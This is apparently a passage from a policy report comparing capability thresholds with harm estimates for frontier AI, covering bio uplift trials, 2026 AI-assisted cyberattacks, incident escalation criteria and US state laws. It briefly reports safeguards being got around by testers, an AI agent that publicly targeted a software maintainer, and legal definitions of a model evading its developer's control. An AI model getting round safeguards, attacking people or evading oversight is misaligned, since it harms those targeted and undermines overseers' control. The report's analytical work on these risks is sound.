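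One of those models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stronger safeguards as a precaution. The trial could not rule out significant help from the models, so it does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

### The same models on written tests

The models of mid-2025 looked far more capable on tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran it.

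Novices also did much better on computer-based biology problems when they had AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI had many of the same models as the laboratory participants, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts.

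Zhang and colleagues describe the overall gain as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The study was also only partly randomised, because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect on planning. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. The table compares these results with those of the laboratory trial.

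| Study | Task | With AI | Internet only | Effect and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Succeed at a typical laboratory task | Not applicable | Not applicable | Estimated risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer biology problems on screen | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
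| UK AI Security Institute | Write a feasible protocol | Not given | Not given | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

Both intervals for on-screen work lie entirely above 1, while both intervals for laboratory work include 1. The studies used different people and tasks, so the table cannot show exactly how much of an on-screen gain is lost in the laboratory. But a developer that relied only on the written results would probably have expected a much larger gain in the laboratory trial, as did most of the experts and forecasters who predicted its outcome.

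Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may miss mistakes that an expert would catch. Even in on-screen tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

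The AI Security Institute is more confident that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. It reports that novices did so in its internal studies and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed, but it gives no success rates. Hong and colleagues had enough successes to test for this link in only one task, and they found none there. A link would also be hard to interpret, because determined people may both ask more questions and make more attempts.

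### Developers' own trials

Companies usually test people's plans rather than their laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants scored 2.53 times as high as the control group with one Claude model and 1.70 times as high with another, according to a comparison of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited none of the six other developers it reviewed with a trial of this kind.

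Anthropic later ran a harder test with PhD-level biologists who had no experience with weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A control group of six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

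The best protocol still had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Yet Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the written virology test, more than two and a half times the experts' average. That score was far above Anthropic's mark for the test, but the model fell well short of the company's mark for notable capability in the protocol trial, which was fewer than 1.8 failures on average.

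A fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 might still matter in practice, because a capable team could find and correct some of the errors by experiment and would have fewer to find. The trial did not measure this, because nobody tried to carry out the protocols. It also left unclear how much the biologists contributed, since the model averaged 4.0 critical failures when it worked alone.

Amazon assessed both the quality of a model's instructions and how much they improved people's attack plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at the company, had people with some scientific education plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned without the model, some with it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes judged the model's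 instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a threshold based on expert-level instruction could therefore have led to a different conclusion from one based on uplift.

The choice of baseline can also change a trial's result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices got more help writing a plan from Beam, the company's new model, than from Kimi K3, an existing one. Because the trial tests marginal risk, it could find little difference even if both models helped novices a great deal. Reflection cautions that the result is not statistically significant and that the study included no laboratory work.

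### Later models and more skilled users

Even a well-designed trial soon goes out of date. Four people worked on the 2025 laboratory trial for more than a year, at a cost of $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. This would work for a model whose developer can tighten safeguards later, but the results would come too late for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

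Anthropic's assessments suggest that the models of 2025 are a poor guide to later ones. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5, released after Mythos Preview, to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a claim that trials with novices cannot test. The METR post calls for new kinds of trials with experts, but acknowledges that these would be harder to staff, score and run safely.

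Users may also get more out of the same model with practice. Participants in the 2025 trial had four hours of training in using AI. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. An attacker could spend months learning what works. But using a model more did not make participants more likely to succeed in the cell-growing task, so practice alone might not be enough.

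Other features of the trial could make it overstate what real novices would achieve. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, did not have to hide their work, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. These advantages raised the success rates of both groups. The trial could therefore have overstated or understated the difference AI made, depending on whether AI helps more with the steps tested or with those left out.

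### The autumn 2026 cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security teams had developed to test defences with AI agents. They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

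The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The centre's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly forecasts that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

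Cheaper attacks can do more harm even if each one is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a gang can afford 100 attempts a month and 2% succeed, so it breaks into two organisations a month. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt by 80%, the same budget pays for 500 attempts, and the gang breaks into ten. A test of whether a model can defeat a well-defended target would not detect this change, because the gang is attacking easy targets in familiar ways.

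For a time, the more advanced capability had shown up mainly in defence. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and to the Linux kernel project, which had patched more than a thousand in a month. AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The attacks the NCSC reported three weeks later don't contradict this, because they relied on old weaknesses. They show that a capability can spread to defenders and attackers at different speeds, and that attackers may not need the most advanced part of it.

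Despite the lack of novelty, the NCSC warned at the start of December that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Attackers' current methods understate what they will be able to do once they have better models or learn to use them well.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not show how many attacks AI added. Suppose a country records 1,000 attacks one autumn and 1,300 the next, and 500 of the later ones involved AI. If nothing else changed, AI added 300 attacks, and the other 200 would have happened anyway. If attacks would otherwise have fallen to 900, AI added 400. If a new criminal group appeared that would have made 150 attacks with or without AI, AI added only 150. An investigator who found traces of AI in all 500 cases could not tell these possibilities apart. The phrase "marked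 rise" specifies neither a number of attacks nor a loss, so it is too vague to test the assumption by Anterola and colleagues that AI would increase phishing attempts by 20%.

### Whether the attackers' models had crossed a threshold

The NCSC's description of the attacks is consistent with many models, so it does not show whether the attackers used one that had crossed a developer's threshold. Some open models had no threshold to cross because their developers, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, had no safety framework.

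A reseller might offer any commercial model, including one that its developer has rated as dangerous and released with strict controls. The buyer would then use it under weaker checks than the developer intended. This would count as leakage in the exposure calculation by Anterola and colleagues, and a developer that considered only its approved customers would leave it out.

Faster and cheaper attacks fit the part of OpenAI's High cyber threshold about removing bottlenecks, but if the targets had neglected basic security, they may not count as "reasonably" well defended. The attacks are much further from OpenAI's Critical threshold because they relied on known weaknesses. Google's wording does not require novelty, but it does require the added harm to be "severe".

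In at least one earlier case, investigators knew which model was used. A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, but its risk policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. Version 2.2 of the policy listed advanced cyberattacks as a potentially serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category (Anterola and colleagues).

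Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used its service. Bengio and colleagues likewise cite AI companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. A developer cannot see how people use a downloaded model on their own computers, so company reports probably overrepresent attacks that use commercial services. This makes it hard to compare the danger of downloadable models and commercial services by counting incidents.

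### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident should prompt international action, drawing on rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. They took their main areas of risk from the EU Code of Practice but did not test the Code's reporting rules. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether similar incidents share a cause. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm.

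The team then worked through ten incidents as in a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They also changed some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. The table groups the cases by result.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-backed espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; a network of websites that fed disinformation into AI training data |
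| Alert: needs support or shared information | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard: needs no international response | Alleged toxin plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting systems; a developer's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. An assessor might rate each image as moderately harmful and see a severe incident only when considering them together. Psychological harm was harder still to assess because it had no starting point. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania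 or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling such cases as banks handle fraud, by tracking the rate and acting when it rises too far above normal.

The study is more useful for finding weak points in the criteria than for measuring how often they work. Gomez and colleagues chose both the criteria and the ten cases, and had no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation, so the five escalations aren't a detection rate. Two of the five also depended on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required level in any single category of the numerical severity scale, although regulators had treated both as serious. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have reached different results.

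Their most useful finding for thresholds is that developers and authorities may each see only part of an incident. A developer may notice that its model has given someone dangerous help, but not what that person did next. Police or hospitals may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. In the alleged toxin plot, Indian authorities stopped the suspects, but nobody had confirmed any use of AI, so the case did not meet the criteria for inclusion. If the suspects did use a model, the evidence about AI and biological weapons is missing a relevant incident.

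### What the absence of a biological catastrophe can show

Years without an AI-assisted biological catastrophe are weak evidence that capability thresholds are too cautious, because a rare event is likely to be absent for a long time even if its probability has risen sharply. On Righetti's estimates, the chance of a year without a deliberate epidemic is 99.85% without the future AI system and 99% with it. Someone who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely would need to see about 81 years without such an epidemic before considering the lower level twice as likely as the higher one.

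Safeguards may also have prevented some attempts, though the evidence on their strength is mixed. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But for biological misuse, this took an expert ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but they were answering test questions, and the safeguards might have been harder to get past if they had asked for help with an actual weapon.

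Few people may want to carry out such an attack. If so, the risk could rise quickly if one capable group decided to attack, and neither a capability test nor a record of past attacks would give much warning. If safeguards are mainly what prevents such attacks, the greater danger would be an equally capable model that people could download and strip of its protections. Developers have some of the information needed to judge between these explanations, because they can see how many users ask for help with weapons, how many try to get around a refusal, and how many give up.

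## What is lost when thresholds are not tied to harm

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards without estimating how much harm a release would do. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't compare companies' risks, add them up, or judge what a safeguard is worth, and nobody tells the public how much risk companies are accepting. Defenders of capability thresholds have replies to each of these complaints, and some are good.

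### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Both models were unusually good at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold.

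OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, though neither had completed the simulated attack, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It kept the same rating for GPT-5.5, so that model's completions of the attack did not trigger the rating. Anterola and colleagues instead present the rating as a threshold working as intended, with a test result that clearly crossed a line set in advance.

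The gap between the models is also less certain than the figures of 2 and 6 suggest, because they come from different rounds of testing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack 3 times in 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the Institute's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10, though OpenAI's system card gives 1 in 10. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

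A fair comparison is therefore 2 against 3, or 3 against 6. Even the wider gap could be due to chance. If both models had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence of a real difference. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

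### What Anthropic did without a cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI restricted its own. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only for defensive security work, to organisations that maintain important software. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

The company monitored prohibited work such as building computer worms, risky work with some legitimate purposes such as writing exploits, and common work such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of these, so that its partners could use the model freely for defence. It planned to block prohibited work, and in many or most cases risky work, on future general-release models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with expanded safeguards, and let security professionals apply for access to models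 with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber standard, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with California law, covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers of capability.

The episode is therefore poor evidence that a company without a threshold will be less careful. The loss falls on outsiders, who cannot tell from the Responsible Scaling Policy how skilled a model must be before Anthropic restricts it, or from the two companies' ratings which release was riskier. An estimate of harm could at least help them compare the releases. On the assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, a model with two completions in ten, offered to the public behind safety filters, would add about $32 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Mythos Preview, limited to vetted users, would add about $0.3 billion. The inputs are rough, but the public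 model would still add more harm even if vetted access let through fifty times as much as they assume.

A shared capability test would allow some comparison without a dollar figure. Both models would have triggered the common minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, so both companies would have had to respond. This works for comparing the models themselves, but the main difference between the two releases was who could use the models, which a test score does not measure. Companies could publish the release condition beside the score, but a reader would still need some estimate of harm to weigh a more capable model under tight access against a less capable one that anyone can use.

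### Adding up risks across models and companies

Society accepts risk from all AI companies together, as Caputo and colleagues point out, while most scholarly discussion looks at one company at a time. Suppose five companies each accept up to 5 expected deaths a year, from separate kinds of attack. A government can add these up and decide whether 25 is too many. If each company instead promises to add safeguards to any model that significantly helps novices, the government can't calculate total expected deaths from those promises.

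Even estimates of harm cannot always be added together, because attackers can substitute one model for another. Suppose attackers would cause 2 expected deaths a year without AI, and 20 with access to any one of four equally good models. Together, the four models add 18 deaths a year. But separate estimates for each model would sum to 72 if each compared its model with a world without AI, and to zero if each compared it with a world that already had the other three. A government would need one estimate for the whole group, which no company could produce from its own data, and a rule for dividing responsibility.

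Anthropic's current policy declines to promise a unilateral pause on the grounds that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Whether pausing alone would help depends on how much this total risk would fall if one company paused and how much it would rise if careless companies then set the pace, and capability thresholds measure neither.

Regulators could limit the total, without having to measure it, by requiring the same safeguards for every model above a capability line. This would be simpler than dividing up a total, and it would remove the advantage of switching to a less careful company's model. But it would do little about models just below the line, or about a line that moves.

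### Risk creep and the choice of baseline

If the baseline for measuring risk moves, total risk can rise through small steps that the rules allow, a problem known as risk creep. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Risk can rise fast when the limit is a percentage, because each increase builds on the last. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. If four companies each release two models a year and every model raises the risk by 9%, the risk nearly quadruples in two years.

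A fixed baseline prevents this, but it favours whichever company releases first, because that company's model can use up nearly the whole allowance. It also becomes less useful over time. Anthropic compares the help its models give with chemical and biological weapons to the help available from 2023 tools. As models improve, nearly all of them will be far better than those tools, and the comparison will no longer distinguish one new model from another. A developer could avoid choosing between baselines by reporting both the rise in risk since a fixed date and the part that its own release adds to what people can already use. Regulators could use the first figure to see how risk is changing across the industry, and the developer could use the second when deciding whether to release.

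Risk can also rise within a tier. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, and did the same for all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Models within the tier improved a great deal over that period. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of its attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and that each success cost less than half as much.

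OpenAI kept strengthening its safeguards and had a Critical threshold above High, which Astra later crossed. But the rating does not show whether the safeguards kept pace with the models' capabilities. If a model's success rate triples and new filters halve the number of attackers who get useful help, the risk is still 50% higher than before.

### What a safeguard or a benefit is worth

Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company estimates the harm a model could do, then chooses safeguards until the remaining harm is acceptable. In their invented example, a new way of training a model to refuse requests costs $500,000 and reduces dangerous answers by 10%. If harm also falls by 10%, the technique prevents $100,000 of harm a year from a model that would otherwise cause $1 million, and $100 million from a model that would otherwise cause $1 billion. A company that knows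 only that its model has crossed a capability threshold cannot tell which case it is in.

Developers can compare safeguards against the same danger without estimating harm. If two filters cost the same and one stops 90% of skilled attackers while the other stops 50%, the first is better whether the attackers would kill ten people or ten thousand. Estimates of harm matter when a company must decide how much protection is enough, or whether to spend its next million dollars on biology or cybersecurity. Caputo and colleagues think a regulator might reasonably require some measures, such as securing a model's weights, whatever they cost. Such a rule would avoid the need to estimate harm but give companies less freedom to find cheaper protection.

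The same difficulty arises with benefits. Anthropic promises in its policy to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count, since withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits, but think they are even harder to measure than risks. Nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to weigh economic growth against deaths from terrorism. Caputo and colleagues would concentrate on harm until methods for assessing benefits improve.

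The limited release of Mythos Preview shows how hard the comparison is even when there is something to count. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so some of the increase may have come from greater spending on the search for flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. A dollar figure for the harm prevented would therefore be as open to dispute as one for the harm caused.

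### Errors on both sides of the line

A model can cross a capability threshold and add little harm. The company may keep the model for internal use, the likely targets may be well defended, or attackers may already have tools that are as good. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completed the attack might fail against a real company with a good security team. According to Epoch AI, sceptics noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is limited evidence that the model's High rating was too cautious, because the safeguards that came with the rating may have helped prevent one.

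A model can also stay below the threshold while criminals use it for common, low-skilled attacks. Suppose one model crosses the threshold because it can help 5 expert groups a year with attacks that each cause $20 million in damage, raising each group's chance of success by 10 percentage points. It adds $10 million a year in expected harm. A second model stays below the threshold because it has no advanced skill, but it makes scams so cheap to run that criminals attempt a million more of them a year, with a 1% success rate and an average loss of $2,000. It adds $20 million a year in expected harm. This matters in practice because most of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated came from low-skilled attacks, and the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used familiar methods.

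Developers can defend treating the first model more strictly. People can usually recover from a fraud, and banks can respond as losses mount, but a pandemic or the collapse of a payment system might overwhelm the institutions that would normally help. A society may reasonably work harder to prevent one event that kills 10,000 people than 10,000 accidents that each kill one person. This is a reason to limit the severity of single events as well as the yearly total, but it does not show that a test of advanced skill is the right way to set either limit.

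### Harms that frameworks leave out

Some critics object that safety frameworks concentrate on speculative disasters while better-documented harms receive less attention. Some chatbot users are already in distress and sexual deepfakes already have victims, while no one has yet died in an AI-assisted pandemic. Anthropic's policy leaves these existing harms to the company's rules for users and its research on social effects. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks outside their set categories.

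OpenAI's system card treats everyday harms differently from weapons and cyberattacks. For everyday harms, it estimates frequency. Using conversations similar to real traffic, OpenAI calculated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break its harassment policy before other protections took effect. The card does not say what rate would be too high. For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI has thresholds, but the card bases its ratings on what the model can do and does not estimate how likely harm is.

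Companies have good reasons to treat frequent harms separately from irreversible disasters. Frequent harms generate complaints, data and lawsuits, so developers can correct their mistakes, while a framework for irreversible disasters has to work the first time. Covering every harm in one document could also weaken its strictest rules. But without a common measure, nobody can check whether companies divide their effort sensibly between the two. Such a measure might not support the critics' case, because even a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh many documented injuries.

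### What the public learns about accepted risk

Companies usually use words rather than numbers to describe the risk they have accepted. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models".

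The last phrase shows that risk could rise from model to model for years and still be called "very low" each time. If a disaster would kill a million people, a yearly chance of one in a million means 1 expected death a year, and a yearly chance of one in a thousand means 1,000. A reasonable person might call both chances very low.

The word "catastrophic" adds a second ambiguity. Anthropic uses it in its voluntary policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, but in its compliance framework the word also covers an incident that kills more than 50 people. A model could therefore pose a low catastrophic risk in the first sense and a much higher one in the second.

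A legislature needs to know how likely a harm is if it wants to compare AI with other dangers, or to set a limit that a company cannot quietly exceed. A description of what a model can do does not provide that probability, but it is still worth publishing, because voters may find "This model could help a science graduate make a known weapon" easier to understand than "an increase of 0.01 percentage points a year". Publishing a probability would not amount to public consent, either. Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out how much risk people accept by surveying those affected or by inferring it from their past choices. Governments could use the resulting figure only if companies also estimated the risk they impose.

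### Whether harm figures give false precision

These are losses only if estimates of harm would be good enough to use. Critics can argue that an estimate with huge error bars only looks scientific, that a company can adjust it until it justifies a release, and that waiting for it would delay safeguards that a capability threshold would trigger early.

Error bars matter less the further an estimate is from the limit. The cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues is far enough above their $1 billion reference point to support a fairly firm judgement about unrestricted public access, but only a tentative one about vetted access.

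Capability tests have large errors too, though developers often report the results as single scores. In different reports, GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in one, two and three of ten attempts. For a result of 2 in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 3% to 56%. Scores also rise with the amount of computing the tester allows, and the AI Security Institute expected them to keep rising beyond the largest amount it used.

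The risk that companies will adjust their estimates to stay under a limit is more serious. A company could bring the same cybercrime estimate below a $50 billion limit just by assuming that defenders' use of AI cancels half the harm from low-skilled attacks, and nobody has measured the true proportion. A rule requiring companies to publish such assumptions before testing a model would make such adjustments harder. It would also help with capability thresholds, which companies can likewise reinterpret once they have the results.

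The argument about delay is the strongest of the three. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to two models before any of its models could complete the simulated attack, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for evidence of losses. Anterola and colleagues favour estimates of harm, but they also chose a trigger that does not depend on such estimates. Under their proposal, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack, over a set number of attempts with a fixed computing budget, is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success would mark a real change whatever the estimated harm in dollars.

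Their trigger requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 10 attempts in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 50.

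A harm-based rule need not cause delay if doubt counts against release. Righetti's range for expected deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, extends far above and below a limit of 10,000 a year. A rule that blocks a release only when the whole range is above the limit would allow this system, while a rule that allows a release only when the whole range is below the limit would block it. With ranges this wide, the second, more cautious rule could block almost every advanced model, including many that would do little harm. It would also reward companies for reporting narrower ranges than their evidence supports.

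## Laws and reports that start from harm

Laws in California and New York specify an amount of harm, and under a European code, developers are expected to estimate how likely and severe harm would be. None of these rules sets a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model, and developers still choose their own thresholds. The harm figures mainly determine which dangers a developer must address and which incidents it must report.

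### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's governor signed the first US law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill from 2024. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

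- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives an amount of harm but no probability. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of such an incident at one in 10,000, the law would not settle whether that risk was "material". The law also does not forbid developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

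Many cyberattacks fall outside the definition because its clause on cyberattacks and crimes covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The clause would not cover a theft of $2 billion from a payment system if a gang closely supervised the AI agent that carried it out. Developers' cyber thresholds do not exclude attacks that humans supervise.

The law also sets a partial baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. Rival models don't count toward the baseline, so a company can't argue that its model's information adds no risk because other models would give the same answers. Meta's old "uniquely enable" test seemed to allow that argument.

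### Thresholds that the law leaves to developers

The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Lawmakers left each company to work out which capabilities could lead to 50 deaths. One company could base its threshold on whether a model helps novices and another on a test score, and neither would have to show that its threshold keeps the chance of such an incident below any particular level.

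California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The state can therefore enforce voluntary promises without proving that anyone was harmed. But this also gives companies a reason to promise little. The attorney general can easily check compliance with a framework that requires extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% on a named test. If the framework instead requires them for any model that "significantly helps" novices, the two sides would first have to argue about what "significantly" means. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

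The harm figure matters more after an incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The threshold is much lower for some other kinds, which require only a single death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. The definition also helps determine which employees the law protects when they report a danger.

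From January 2027 the state must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Anterola and colleagues think such reports could greatly improve estimates like theirs, which currently rely on assumed numbers of attacks. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk are less likely to change. A state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for catastrophic risk.

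### New York's version and a possible federal law

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law and also lets developers write their own thresholds. The table shows the main differences.

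| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" thresholds and other topics | "In detail", how the company "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
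| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's department also has broad power to make rules, and it might use this power to define what counts as describing a threshold "in detail". That could make vague wording harder to defend.

Federal law could override both states' laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By its own terms, California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

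Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would go further. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

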